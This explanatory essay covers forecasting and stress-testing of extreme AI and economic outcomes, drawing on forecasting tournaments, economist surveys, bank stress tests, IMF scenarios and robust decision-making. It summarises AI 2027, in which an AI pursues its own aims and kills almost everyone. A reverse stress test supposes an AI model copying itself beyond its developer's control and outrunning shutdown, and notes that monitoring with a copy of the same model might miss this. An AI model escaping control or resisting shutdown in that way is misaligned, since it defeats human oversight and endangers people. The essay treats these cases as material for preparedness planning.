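The logarithmic score gives forecasters a better incentive, but it can't make up for missing data. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. In that case, the forecaster who said 0.1% every time scores better under both rules than one who correctly said 1%. Forecasts of human extinction couldn't be scored if it happened, because nobody would be alive to score them.

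### Judging forecasters by disasters

People often judge forecasters only after something terrible has happened. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters this way rewards people who always predict disaster. In the paper's simulation, a forecaster who uses all the available information has an average error of 0.64. A second forecaster adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts and has an average error of 2.51. But the second forecaster looks better when judged only on the highest 5% of outcomes, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the first.

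A tail-weighted score avoids this problem. The most common one, which *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) applies to heavy rain, is

$$\text{penalty} = \int_{t}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the actual outcome $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every level above a high threshold $t$. It also includes occasions when nothing extreme happened, so repeated false alarms worsen a forecaster's score.

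Suppose an economy grows by 20% in one year out of a hundred and by less than 10% in all the others. One forecaster gives the boom a 1% chance every year, and another gives it a 20% chance. With a threshold of 10% growth, they receive the following penalties.

| | Says 1% every year | Says 20% every year |
|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary year | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| The boom year | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Total over 100 years | 9.9 | 46 |

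The alarmist wins in the boom year but does much worse over the century.

Tail-weighted scores are more useful for identifying poor forecasts than for choosing between good ones. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) uses such a score to evaluate three statistical methods for correcting raw rainfall forecasts. All three beat the raw forecasts by more on heavy rain than overall, but their scores were almost indistinguishable. Tail-weighted scoring also requires past extremes, and there are none yet for AI.

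### Better ways to ask

**Relative-risk questions** compare an unfamiliar risk with a familiar one. A forecaster might be asked whether AI is more likely than a natural pandemic to kill a million people this decade, and by what factor. People may find this easier than estimating a probability directly. But if a forecaster thinks AI is three times as likely to do so, and estimates for the pandemic range from 0.1% to 2%, the probability for AI could be between 0.3% and 6%. There is also little evidence for this method. FRI's follow-up survey came closest to testing it, but its lightning example may have influenced the answers it was meant to clarify.

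**Conditional trees** break an unlikely event into steps that are each more likely. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AI will automate most research by some date, a 10% chance that people would then lose control of an important system, and a 3% chance that this would kill a million people. Multiplying these gives 0.09%. She never has to estimate a probability that small, and people can check the first step within a few years. But the errors also multiply, so if each estimate is 1.5 times too high, the result is 3.4 times too high. The result will be too low if the tree leaves out another route to the same disaster.

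Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed using such trees in forecasting tournaments but didn't test them. They estimated that better trees would make policies against a risk about 10% more effective, but described this figure as guesswork.

A full probability distribution is more informative than a single best guess. Two economists might both expect growth of 2.5%, but one might see a 10% chance of growth above 4% and the other a 10% chance of growth above 12%. A forecaster can describe her distribution by giving probabilities for fixed ranges, or the values she thinks the outcome has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of staying below.

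*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,147 people to compare asking for values at set probabilities with asking for the probabilities of ranges. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 when they gave values and 0.26 when they gave probabilities, so asking for values is better for finding skilled forecasters. However, some people gave values in an impossible order, and the study doesn't show how well anyone judges outcomes beyond the 5% and 95% points. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest going further and asking for the level that an outcome has only a 0.1% chance of passing.

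**Performance weighting**, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed, gives more influence to experts who do well on test questions whose answers are known to the organiser but not to them. Suppose each expert gives a 90% range for ten quantities. A well-calibrated expert would miss about one and have about a 1 in 600 chance of missing five or more, so an expert who misses five gets almost no weight. Among the well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

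In tests by Cooke and others, this method has generally done better than treating all experts equally, although its advantage is smaller on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Its value for extreme AI outcomes is less clear. Ten questions about past AI progress can be enough to show that an expert's 90% ranges are far too narrow, but checking her one-in-a-thousand estimates would take thousands of questions, all drawn from ordinary conditions.

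### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI ran a tournament on extreme risks from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. FRI rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

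The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert put it at 3%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 1% and 6%. Karger, who helped organise the forecasting, warned in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit such low probabilities. The gap between the groups is still informative because both answered in the same format.

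Months of discussion hardly narrowed the disagreement between participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody would check their long-range forecasts any time soon. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

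Some of the short-range forecasts have now resolved. The table, based on Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
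| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. A reasonable estimate is that these four results favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four. The factor would be about 65 if the results were independent, but all four largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved very quickly after 2022. The estimate applies only to the speed of progress, since someone can expect very capable AI soon and still think it is unlikely to kill everyone.

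Neither group underestimated technological progress in general. Both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were more than 30 times too high. Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was not clearly more accurate than extending the current trend.

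Participants who did better on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so FRI can't yet use short-range accuracy to decide which group to trust about 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

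### Economists' forecasts of rapid AI progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) studied economic growth using conditional questions and full distributions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

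Participants first read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and AI researchers do years of work in months or days.

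An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13% chance.

The next table shows the median forecasts for average annual growth in US GDP. The ranges in the last column run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

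| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The economists' overall forecast for 2025–2029 was higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which were around 2%. Still, a one-point increase in growth, which would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast, is a modest effect for machines that outperform people at most work.

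Medians can hide a minority that takes extreme outcomes seriously. If 90 out of 100 forecasters gave an event a 0.1% chance and the other ten gave it 30%, the median would be 0.1% but the average would be 3.1%. Karger and colleagues therefore also averaged the economists' full distributions. For 2045–2049 with rapid progress, this raised the 90th percentile for growth from 7.0% to 8.4%. But they capped the distributions at 10% growth, and the AI experts' 90th percentile reached the cap, so the averaged forecasts can't show how far above 10% those experts thought growth might go.

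The economists' answers imply a very low chance of extreme growth in 2045–2049. Even if progress is rapid, their 90th percentile for growth is 8.4%, so they give growth above 10% less than a 10% chance. Rapid progress has a 14% chance, so it adds less than 1.4 percentage points to the overall probability of growth above 10%. If the chance of such growth under rapid progress were 50%, rapid progress would add 7 points.

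### Evidence or another projection?

Economists had good reasons to expect a gap between what AI can do and what it does for growth. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Many people who work on AI probably underestimate these obstacles.

But most of these reasons come from the current regime. Electric motors made workers more productive, while the machines in the rapid scenario could replace most workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. That argument would apply whatever the scenario assumed about AI. US growth averaged about 4.1% from 1951 to 1973, higher than the economists'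 median forecast for an economy with superhuman machines, although the population was growing faster then.

The answers are also weak evidence against a short boom, because the forecast periods could miss one. Rapid progress is defined by AI's abilities at the end of 2030, so the 2025–2029 forecasts mostly cover the years before AI reaches that level, and the 2045–2049 forecasts start more than 14 years later. A forecaster could expect 15% growth for several years in the 2030s and still answer 3.5% for 2045–2049. One economist wrote that growth in the late 2040s would depend on whether adoption was already complete.

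The 3.5% is best read as an informed projection from the same history that growth models use. It adds economists' judgement about obstacles that those models leave out, but it isn't an independent check on them. The uncertainty about this judgement is also much larger than the median suggests. For growth up to 2030, disagreement about AI's economic effects at a given level of progress explained 16.1% of the variation in forecasts, while disagreement about how fast AI will progress explained only 0.3%. (Most of the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty.)

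A superforecaster who took part criticised the results in the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). In a similar FRI survey in February, the forecaster had given rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% range of 11% to 85%. In the post, the forecaster argues that other participants relied too heavily on historical growth rates and suggests that many forecasts are too cautious by a factor of about ten. The forecaster also argues that the distinction between AI's abilities and its adoption does not hold over longer periods, because capable AI could start and run new companies instead of waiting for old ones to change.

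The point about adoption is strong, and it challenges the main reason economists gave for slow growth. Another criticism, about who took part, is harder to assess. FRI listed 2,209 AI industry professionals before removing duplicates, and only 30 completed the survey. Those who expected the fastest change may have been too busy to spend eight hours on it, but nobody knows how the people who didn't complete it would have answered.

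The critic's own forecast has problems too. Growth of 32% a year for 20 years would make the economy about 260 times larger, and 85% would make it more than 200,000 times larger. The post supports such rates with a model that treats economic history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. The model also extrapolates from the past, but from a few transitions instead of recent decades.

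### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, five people bet on whether the US economy will have a year of extreme growth by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 on extreme growth. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. Moll and Imas consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years.

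MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count as a boom. Only humans count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if the chance of fast growth is 20% over the whole period, or about 3% in each year. The Student-t calculation based on the last 25 years of US growth put the chance of 15% growth at about one in seven million per year. But the bet shows only which side of 20% each person is on, not his forecast. Moll would expect to profit whether he thought the chance was 19% or 0.1%, and MacAskill would whether he thought it was 21% or 90%.

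Even that depends on how much the money will be worth to them. The stakes rise with inflation, but people who have just lived through an enormous boom may be rich enough that an extra dollar matters less to them. If a dollar is worth half as much to them after a boom, the bet is fair only if fast growth has a 33% chance. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity, so this may matter less to him. The result will also be weak evidence of who was better calibrated, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

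### Language models as forecasters

Forecasters can also ask language models for probabilities, and newer models generally do better on ordinary yes-or-no questions. But Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts when a quantity was growing faster and faster and the growth might suddenly end.

In one experiment, about 30 models forecast the course of 50 simulated epidemics from early data presented as unlabelled numbers. Infections grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. More capable models tended to forecast less accurately, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. In a second set of series, growth was linear before the same kind of fall, and the correlation was +0.61. A sudden fall therefore wasn't enough to make more capable models less accurate, which happened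 only after accelerating growth.

More capable models identified the exponential pattern more reliably and extended it further. They raised the top of their forecast range but left the bottom almost unchanged, so their errors were very large when growth stopped. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, wrote that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s. It still extended the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

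The usual way of scoring such forecasts hides the problem. Suppose two models each give a 40% chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases. If it does, the first predicts 2,000 cases and the second predicts 100,000. If cases fall to 100 instead, both models get the same Brier score on whether cases would exceed 1,000. But adding up the Brier scores for every level above 1,000 gives the second model a penalty 99 times as large. In a simulated strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models scored better on yes-or-no questions but worse when they had to forecast the full range of outcomes.

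The effect also appeared in data on COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation, but Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because the growth had ended. Their best real-world evidence comes from measles, for which they used every suitable US season from 1928 to 1962. More capable models were better at forecasting measles cases two weeks ahead but worse at 16 weeks. Telling the models what the numbers represented solved the problem for COVID-19, partly solved it for measles and made no difference for hyperinflation.

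These results are a reason to be careful when asking a language model to extend a fast-growing AI trend, such as METR's time horizon. But a high upper range isn't always a mistake. If the epidemic in the example had reached 100,000 cases, the second model would have scored far better. On measles, the more capable models' high forecasts matched the worst outbreaks better, but most seasons were milder.

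## Stress scenarios

In a stress scenario, analysts describe a severe but coherent course of events, work out what it would do to a bank, a company or a country, and decide whether the damage would be bearable. They do this without estimating how likely the events are. Banks and their regulators have the most experience with this method, and they came to rely on it after fitted models failed.

### From value-at-risk to stress tests

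Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, large banks measured trading risk mainly by value-at-risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on a small share of days. If a bank's 99% one-day value-at-risk is $23 million, it can expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. Banks usually estimated the figure from the previous few years of prices, and international rules required only one year of data.

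Suppose a bank's daily profits follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million, which gives a 99% value-at-risk of $23 million. If a crisis triples the standard deviation, the bank will lose more than $23 million on 22% of trading days, or about 55 days a year. Value-at-risk also doesn't measure how bad the worst 1% of days could be. Two banks could both have a value-at-risk of $23 million even if one could lose at most $30 million in a day and the other $3 billion.

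In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. On a bell curve, the chance of even one such day is less than one in $10^{137}$. It is far more likely that the standard deviation came from calmer markets and no longer applied.

In early 2009 US regulators assessed how the 19 largest banking groups would cope with a deep recession. They estimated that the groups would lose about $600 billion over two years and told ten of them to add a total of $75 billion in capital. Unemployment in 2009 was 9.3%, higher than the 8.9% in the regulators' severe scenario, but by then the banks had more capital to absorb losses. Since the crisis, US law has required regular stress tests for large banks.

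### How a bank stress test works

Take an invented bank with $100 billion of loans.

1. The regulator chooses a severe path for the economy. In this case, unemployment rises from 4% to 10% within two years.
2. A loss model converts the path into losses. In past data, banks like this one lost 1% of their loans over two ordinary years, plus 0.8% for each point by which unemployment rose. The model therefore predicts a loss of 5.8%, or $5.8 billion.
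3. The regulator calculates how much capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) would remain. The bank starts with $10 billion, earns $2 billion before losses, and ends with $6.2 billion, or 6.2% of its loans.
4. The regulator compares this with a minimum, here 4.5%. The bank passes. If it had failed, it would have had to raise capital, stop paying dividends or lend less.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) runs a similar test on banks around the world. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) report that banks with 22% of global banking assets would end the IMF's severe scenario below their regulatory limits, up from 18% a year earlier.

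In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. British regulators have required banks to do this since 2010. The invented bank would fall below the minimum if it lost more than $7.5 billion. That would happen if unemployment reached 12.1%, or if it reached the original 10% and each point cost the bank 1.08% of its loans instead of 0.8%. The ordinary test does not reveal the second possibility because it takes the 0.8% as given.

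### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, owned or guaranteed roughly half of all US mortgages before the crisis. From 2002 their regulator required them to hold enough capital to survive a ten-year stress scenario that combined large changes in interest rates with mortgage losses based on the worst that any large region of the country had suffered. Both companies met the requirement in early 2008. In September the government had to take them over, and the US Treasury eventually put about $187 billion into them.

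Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found two main faults in the test. The regulator had fitted its loss model to older mortgages and never updated it while the rule was in force, although lending changed a great deal during the housing boom. The test's assumed path for house prices also turned out to be too mild. Each fault made the test underestimate mortgage losses and therefore the capital the companies needed.

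Even a severe scenario can understate losses if the loss model is out of date. Suppose the invented bank starts lending to riskier borrowers, and each point of unemployment now costs it 1.6% of its loans. A rise in unemployment to 10% would then cost $10.6 billion and leave it with capital of only 1.4%. A regulator still using the old model would predict capital of 6.2% and pass the bank. Under the old model, the bank would fail the test in any scenario with unemployment above 12.1%, but the predicted loss would reach $10.6 billion only at 16%.

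The main warning for AI is that modelers can easily write down an extreme scenario but calculate its consequences with equations fitted to ordinary years. The result can then be just as misleading as a forecast from those equations.

### The IMF's three scenarios

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, includes a box of scenarios alongside its main forecast and shows how each would change the level of GDP. Deniz Igan of the IMF's research department explained three AI scenarios in an interview with the Chinese news service Yicai (葛 2026, *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*).

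| | Strong payoff | Bottlenecks | Market correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Faster adoption raises global TFP by 0.8% over ten years | Asian hardware makers can't meet demand, and productivity gains arrive late | Productivity disappoints, US shares fall by 20%, and borrowing becomes harder |
| Global GDP compared with the main forecast | 0.6% higher by 2029 | 0.2% higher by 2029 | 1.1% lower by 2028 |
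| Other effects | GDP almost 1% higher in the long run | US inflation 0.4 points higher by 2028 | GDP 1.8% lower in the US and 1.7% lower in Asia |

*全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (凤凰网, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, reports that in the worst case a bust could cut global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. But another Yicai article, 葛 (2026), *IMF答一财*, describes an IMF scenario in which investment falls by up to 1.3% and GDP by only 0.4%. The 1.3 may therefore refer to investment, and Igan's 1.1% is the safer figure for GDP.

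None of the three scenarios is extreme. US shares fell by about half after the dot-com boom, by more than half in 2007–09, by a third in 2020 and by a quarter in 2022, so a 20% fall would be smaller than any of these. The effect on output is also mild compared with the last financial crisis. In April 2008 the IMF forecast global growth of 3.8% for 2009, but the world economy shrank slightly.

The good scenario is even more cautious. Its TFP gain of 0.8% over ten years is only slightly above Acemoglu's 0.66% for the United States, which was among the lowest of the task-based estimates. In the same month, the IMF's own head, Georgieva (2026), suggested in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year for a decade, which would make the economy about 5% larger. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the IMF's main forecast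 may already include some gains from AI, but scenarios meant to cover the possibilities should probably include the one its own head describes.

The IMF's stress scenario is a loss of investor confidence in AI. To estimate the effect on GDP, the IMF needs estimates of how much people cut their spending when their shares lose value, how much companies cut investment, and how far the damage spreads through trade. Economists base such estimates on past downturns, which involved little financing like that of AI today. Vamvakidis and Wu describe 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their partners exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If one of these companies cuts its spending, another loses the revenue it needs to repay its debts. Estimates from past downturns could therefore understate the damage, as past mortgage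 losses did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

The IMF's analysis includes an AI disaster only as something that could frighten investors. Georgieva mentions cyberattacks and incidents with the most advanced models as possible triggers for a loss of confidence. She also describes a separate danger, that a cyberattack could stop payments or cut people off from their deposits. Neither the 20% fall in shares nor the 1.1% fall in GDP is an estimate of the effect of a catastrophic AI failure.

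The scenarios are still useful even though the IMF has not said which is most likely, because the decisions it has in mind don't depend on knowing the chance of a bust. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend that regulators make banks hold more capital against loans to the AI sector and limit how much banks lend to it. They add that governments have less room than in past crises to support the economy after a bust, because debt is high and inflation is rising again. Igan wants central banks to explain in advance how they would respond in each scenario.

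### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, uses a growth model that is "calibrated" in the economists' sense to compare two extremes. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can make as many copies as their computing power allows. Sytsma ran the model many times for 2025–2045 with randomly drawn inputs. The economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large as in Tool World.

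A gap of 3.8 points a year for 20 years would make Agent World's economy only about 2.1 times as large as Tool World's, not 3.6 times. A heavy tail probably explains the difference. In some runs Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger, and a few results like that can dominate an average. The 3.6 figure mostly reflects these extreme runs, which barely affect the median. The median gap in growth was 2.6 points, which would make Agent World about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

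Sytsma stress-tests a policy that limits how independently AI may act. The model's equations for research assume that relationships found in past data still hold, including that new ideas are getting harder to discover. Sytsma acknowledges that advanced AI might change those relationships and speed up growth further. The two most important inputs, how much computing power an AI agent needs and how much of its income the economy invests in computing, have no close historical equivalent.

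The study is meant to help governments decide how much autonomy to allow. According to the model, giving up Agent World until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP. Agent World assumes that AI is safe, so the study estimates the benefits of autonomy but not the risks. Dividing the estimate by the cost of a catastrophe gives a break-even risk. If a catastrophe would cost 50 years of GDP, for example, the sacrifice would be justified if agents raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. This threshold helps show which disagreements about the risk would change the decision.

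### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is closer to what most people mean by an extreme scenario. It tells, month by month, the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By March 2027 they program better than the best humans. Later that year, the company finds evidence that its newest model is pursuing aims of its own, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only a few months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps going, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and keeps control, although a few people end up with enormous power.

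This scenario tests whether a company and a government could make good decisions under extreme time pressure, but its dates come partly from fitted trends. The forecast behind them extrapolated METR's time-horizon trend and gave weight to a curve on which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling on such a curve takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. As with the hyperbola that Epoch AI tested, the functional form guarantees an explosion, and the data mostly affect its date.

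The scenario's central decision would be just as hard in 2032 as in 2027, so a reader can reject the dates and still learn from it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also ran role-playing exercises in which people acted as company leaders and officials. Unlike a bank stress test, the scenario has no pass mark, and nobody has to act on it.

### A reverse stress test for losing control of an AI

Companies and governments could get more practical results by starting from a failure and working backwards. Suppose an AI model has copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control, and nobody can shut down all the copies. For this to happen, the people responsible for stopping the model must have acted more slowly than it did. The times below are invented, but a developer could measure its own response times in a drill.

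| Step after the first automatic alert | Who is responsible | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read the alert and recognise that it is serious | Developer's security staff | 20 |
| Confirm it and inform management | Security staff | 8 |
| Decide to shut the model down | Executives | 24 |
| Find and stop the copies | Cloud computing companies | 12 |
| Total | | 64 |

If the model takes 48 hours to spread too far, the institutions' 64-hour response is 16 hours too slow. Allowing the staff on duty to pause the model without asking the executives could cut the third step to one hour and the total to 41. Analysts can identify this improvement without estimating the probability of the disaster.

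The next step is to ask what would make the table too optimistic. The alert might never come, perhaps because the developer monitors the model with a copy of the same model. Anthropic failed to notice a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months. Executives might delay the shutdown because it would cost tens of millions of dollars a day in lost sales, in which case someone outside the company may need the legal power to order it. The cloud companies might have no duty to act on a competitor's warning, or no staff available on a Sunday night.

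Like the bank's test, this one depends on an uncertain number, in this case the time the model needs to spread. If it could spread in ten hours, no procedure that waits for several groups of people would be fast enough. The developer would need to shut the model down automatically or keep it off outside networks from the start. More capable models will probably spread faster, so the same procedure could pass this year and fail next year.

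### Vivid stories and missing ones

A detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The typical answer was 0.14%. They asked other forecasters for the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and this suspension, and the typical answer was 0.47%. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion supplies a reason that makes the suspension easier to imagine.

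The same could easily happen to readers of *AI 2027*. If a story has 20 independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 1%. The general danger is more likely than any one story, because many different stories could end in the same way. Analysts can reduce the problem by writing several quite different routes to one failure. The table of response times also helps here, because it applies to any route that begins with an alert.

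People may also fail to imagine the crisis that comes. In February 2020 the US Federal Reserve published a severe scenario for that year's bank stress tests in which unemployment peaked at 10%. Two months later actual unemployment was almost 15%, because of a pandemic that wasn't in the scenario. Large banks survived, partly because governments spent huge sums to support the economy and partly because capital absorbs losses whatever causes them.

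But protection against one danger doesn't always help with another. In the Federal Reserve's severe stress test scenario for 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero. In reality they rose sharply, which reduced the value of the bonds that banks owned, and in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but that year's test would have missed its main weakness. For AI, this is a reason to prioritise measures that work against many kinds of failure, such as the ability to shut a system down quickly, over defences against the particular disasters people have written about.

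### Setting priorities without probabilities

The most serious objection is that governments can't set priorities by severity alone. A government could spend its whole budget preparing for terrible scenarios and still have more to prepare for. Nordhaus similarly objected to spending trillions to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit.

Robust decision-making is the best-developed answer. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set it out at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures, often thousands, instead of agreeing on one forecast and choosing the best policy for it. They look for the conditions in which a policy does badly, try to improve it, and consider probabilities only at the end, once they know which ones matter.

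The table illustrates this with invented results, in billions of dollars, for three policies in three futures. "Prepare" means paying for inspections, emergency powers and regular drills.

| | Slow progress | AI boom | AI disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | +1,000 | −2,000 |
| Prepare | −20 | +950 | −800 |
| Ban advanced AI | −200 | −200 | −200 |

One way to compare the policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. The largest regret is $1,800 billion for doing nothing and $600 billion for preparing, both in a disaster, and $1,200 billion for a ban, in a boom. Preparing is not the best policy in any of the futures, but its largest regret is the smallest of the three.

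Some people will object that minimising regret gives an extremely unlikely disaster too much influence. Readers can also use the table to calculate the probability of disaster at which the best choice changes. Preparing costs $20 billion to $50 billion if there is no disaster and saves $1,200 billion if there is one. However likely the boom is, preparing is therefore better than doing nothing if the chance of disaster is above 4%, and worse if it is below 1.6%. A ban is better than preparing only if the chance of disaster is above 23%, or higher still if a boom is possible. People who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 20% should therefore both prepare.

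Robust decision-making therefore still uses probabilities, but analysts only have to judge whether an AI disaster is more or less likely than about 2–4%, which is easier than estimating how likely it is. Severity still matters because it determines the thresholds. If preparing saved only $100 billion in a disaster, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of one was above 17–33%.

RAND researchers used the method to help a water agency in southern California test its long-term plan against many combinations of climate, demand and costs. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then watch for those conditions and decide in advance what to do if they appeared, without settling on one climate forecast.

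Simulating thousands of futures is harder for AI. The water agency had a decent model of how rain, pipes and reservoirs behave, but anyone simulating AI futures has to generate them with growth models, capability trends or judgement. A thousand runs of a model that limits AI to cognitive work would include no future with cheap, capable robots. The number of futures matters less than how different they are, so using several models with different basic assumptions is better than varying the inputs of one.

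Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a simple stress exercise, an IMF workshop in which experts considered two five-year paths. In one, businesses adopt AI slowly and unevenly, while in the other it spreads quickly and replaces many workers early on. Both could reduce wage-tax revenue and increase the need for social spending, so tax and welfare reform looks sensible either way. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that there is no single "baseline" future and that policies should work across a wide range of possible ones.

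However, both paths assume rapid progress in AI's abilities. The workshop therefore tested whether the reforms would work at different speeds of adoption, but not whether they would be worth their cost if progress stalled or would help after a catastrophe.
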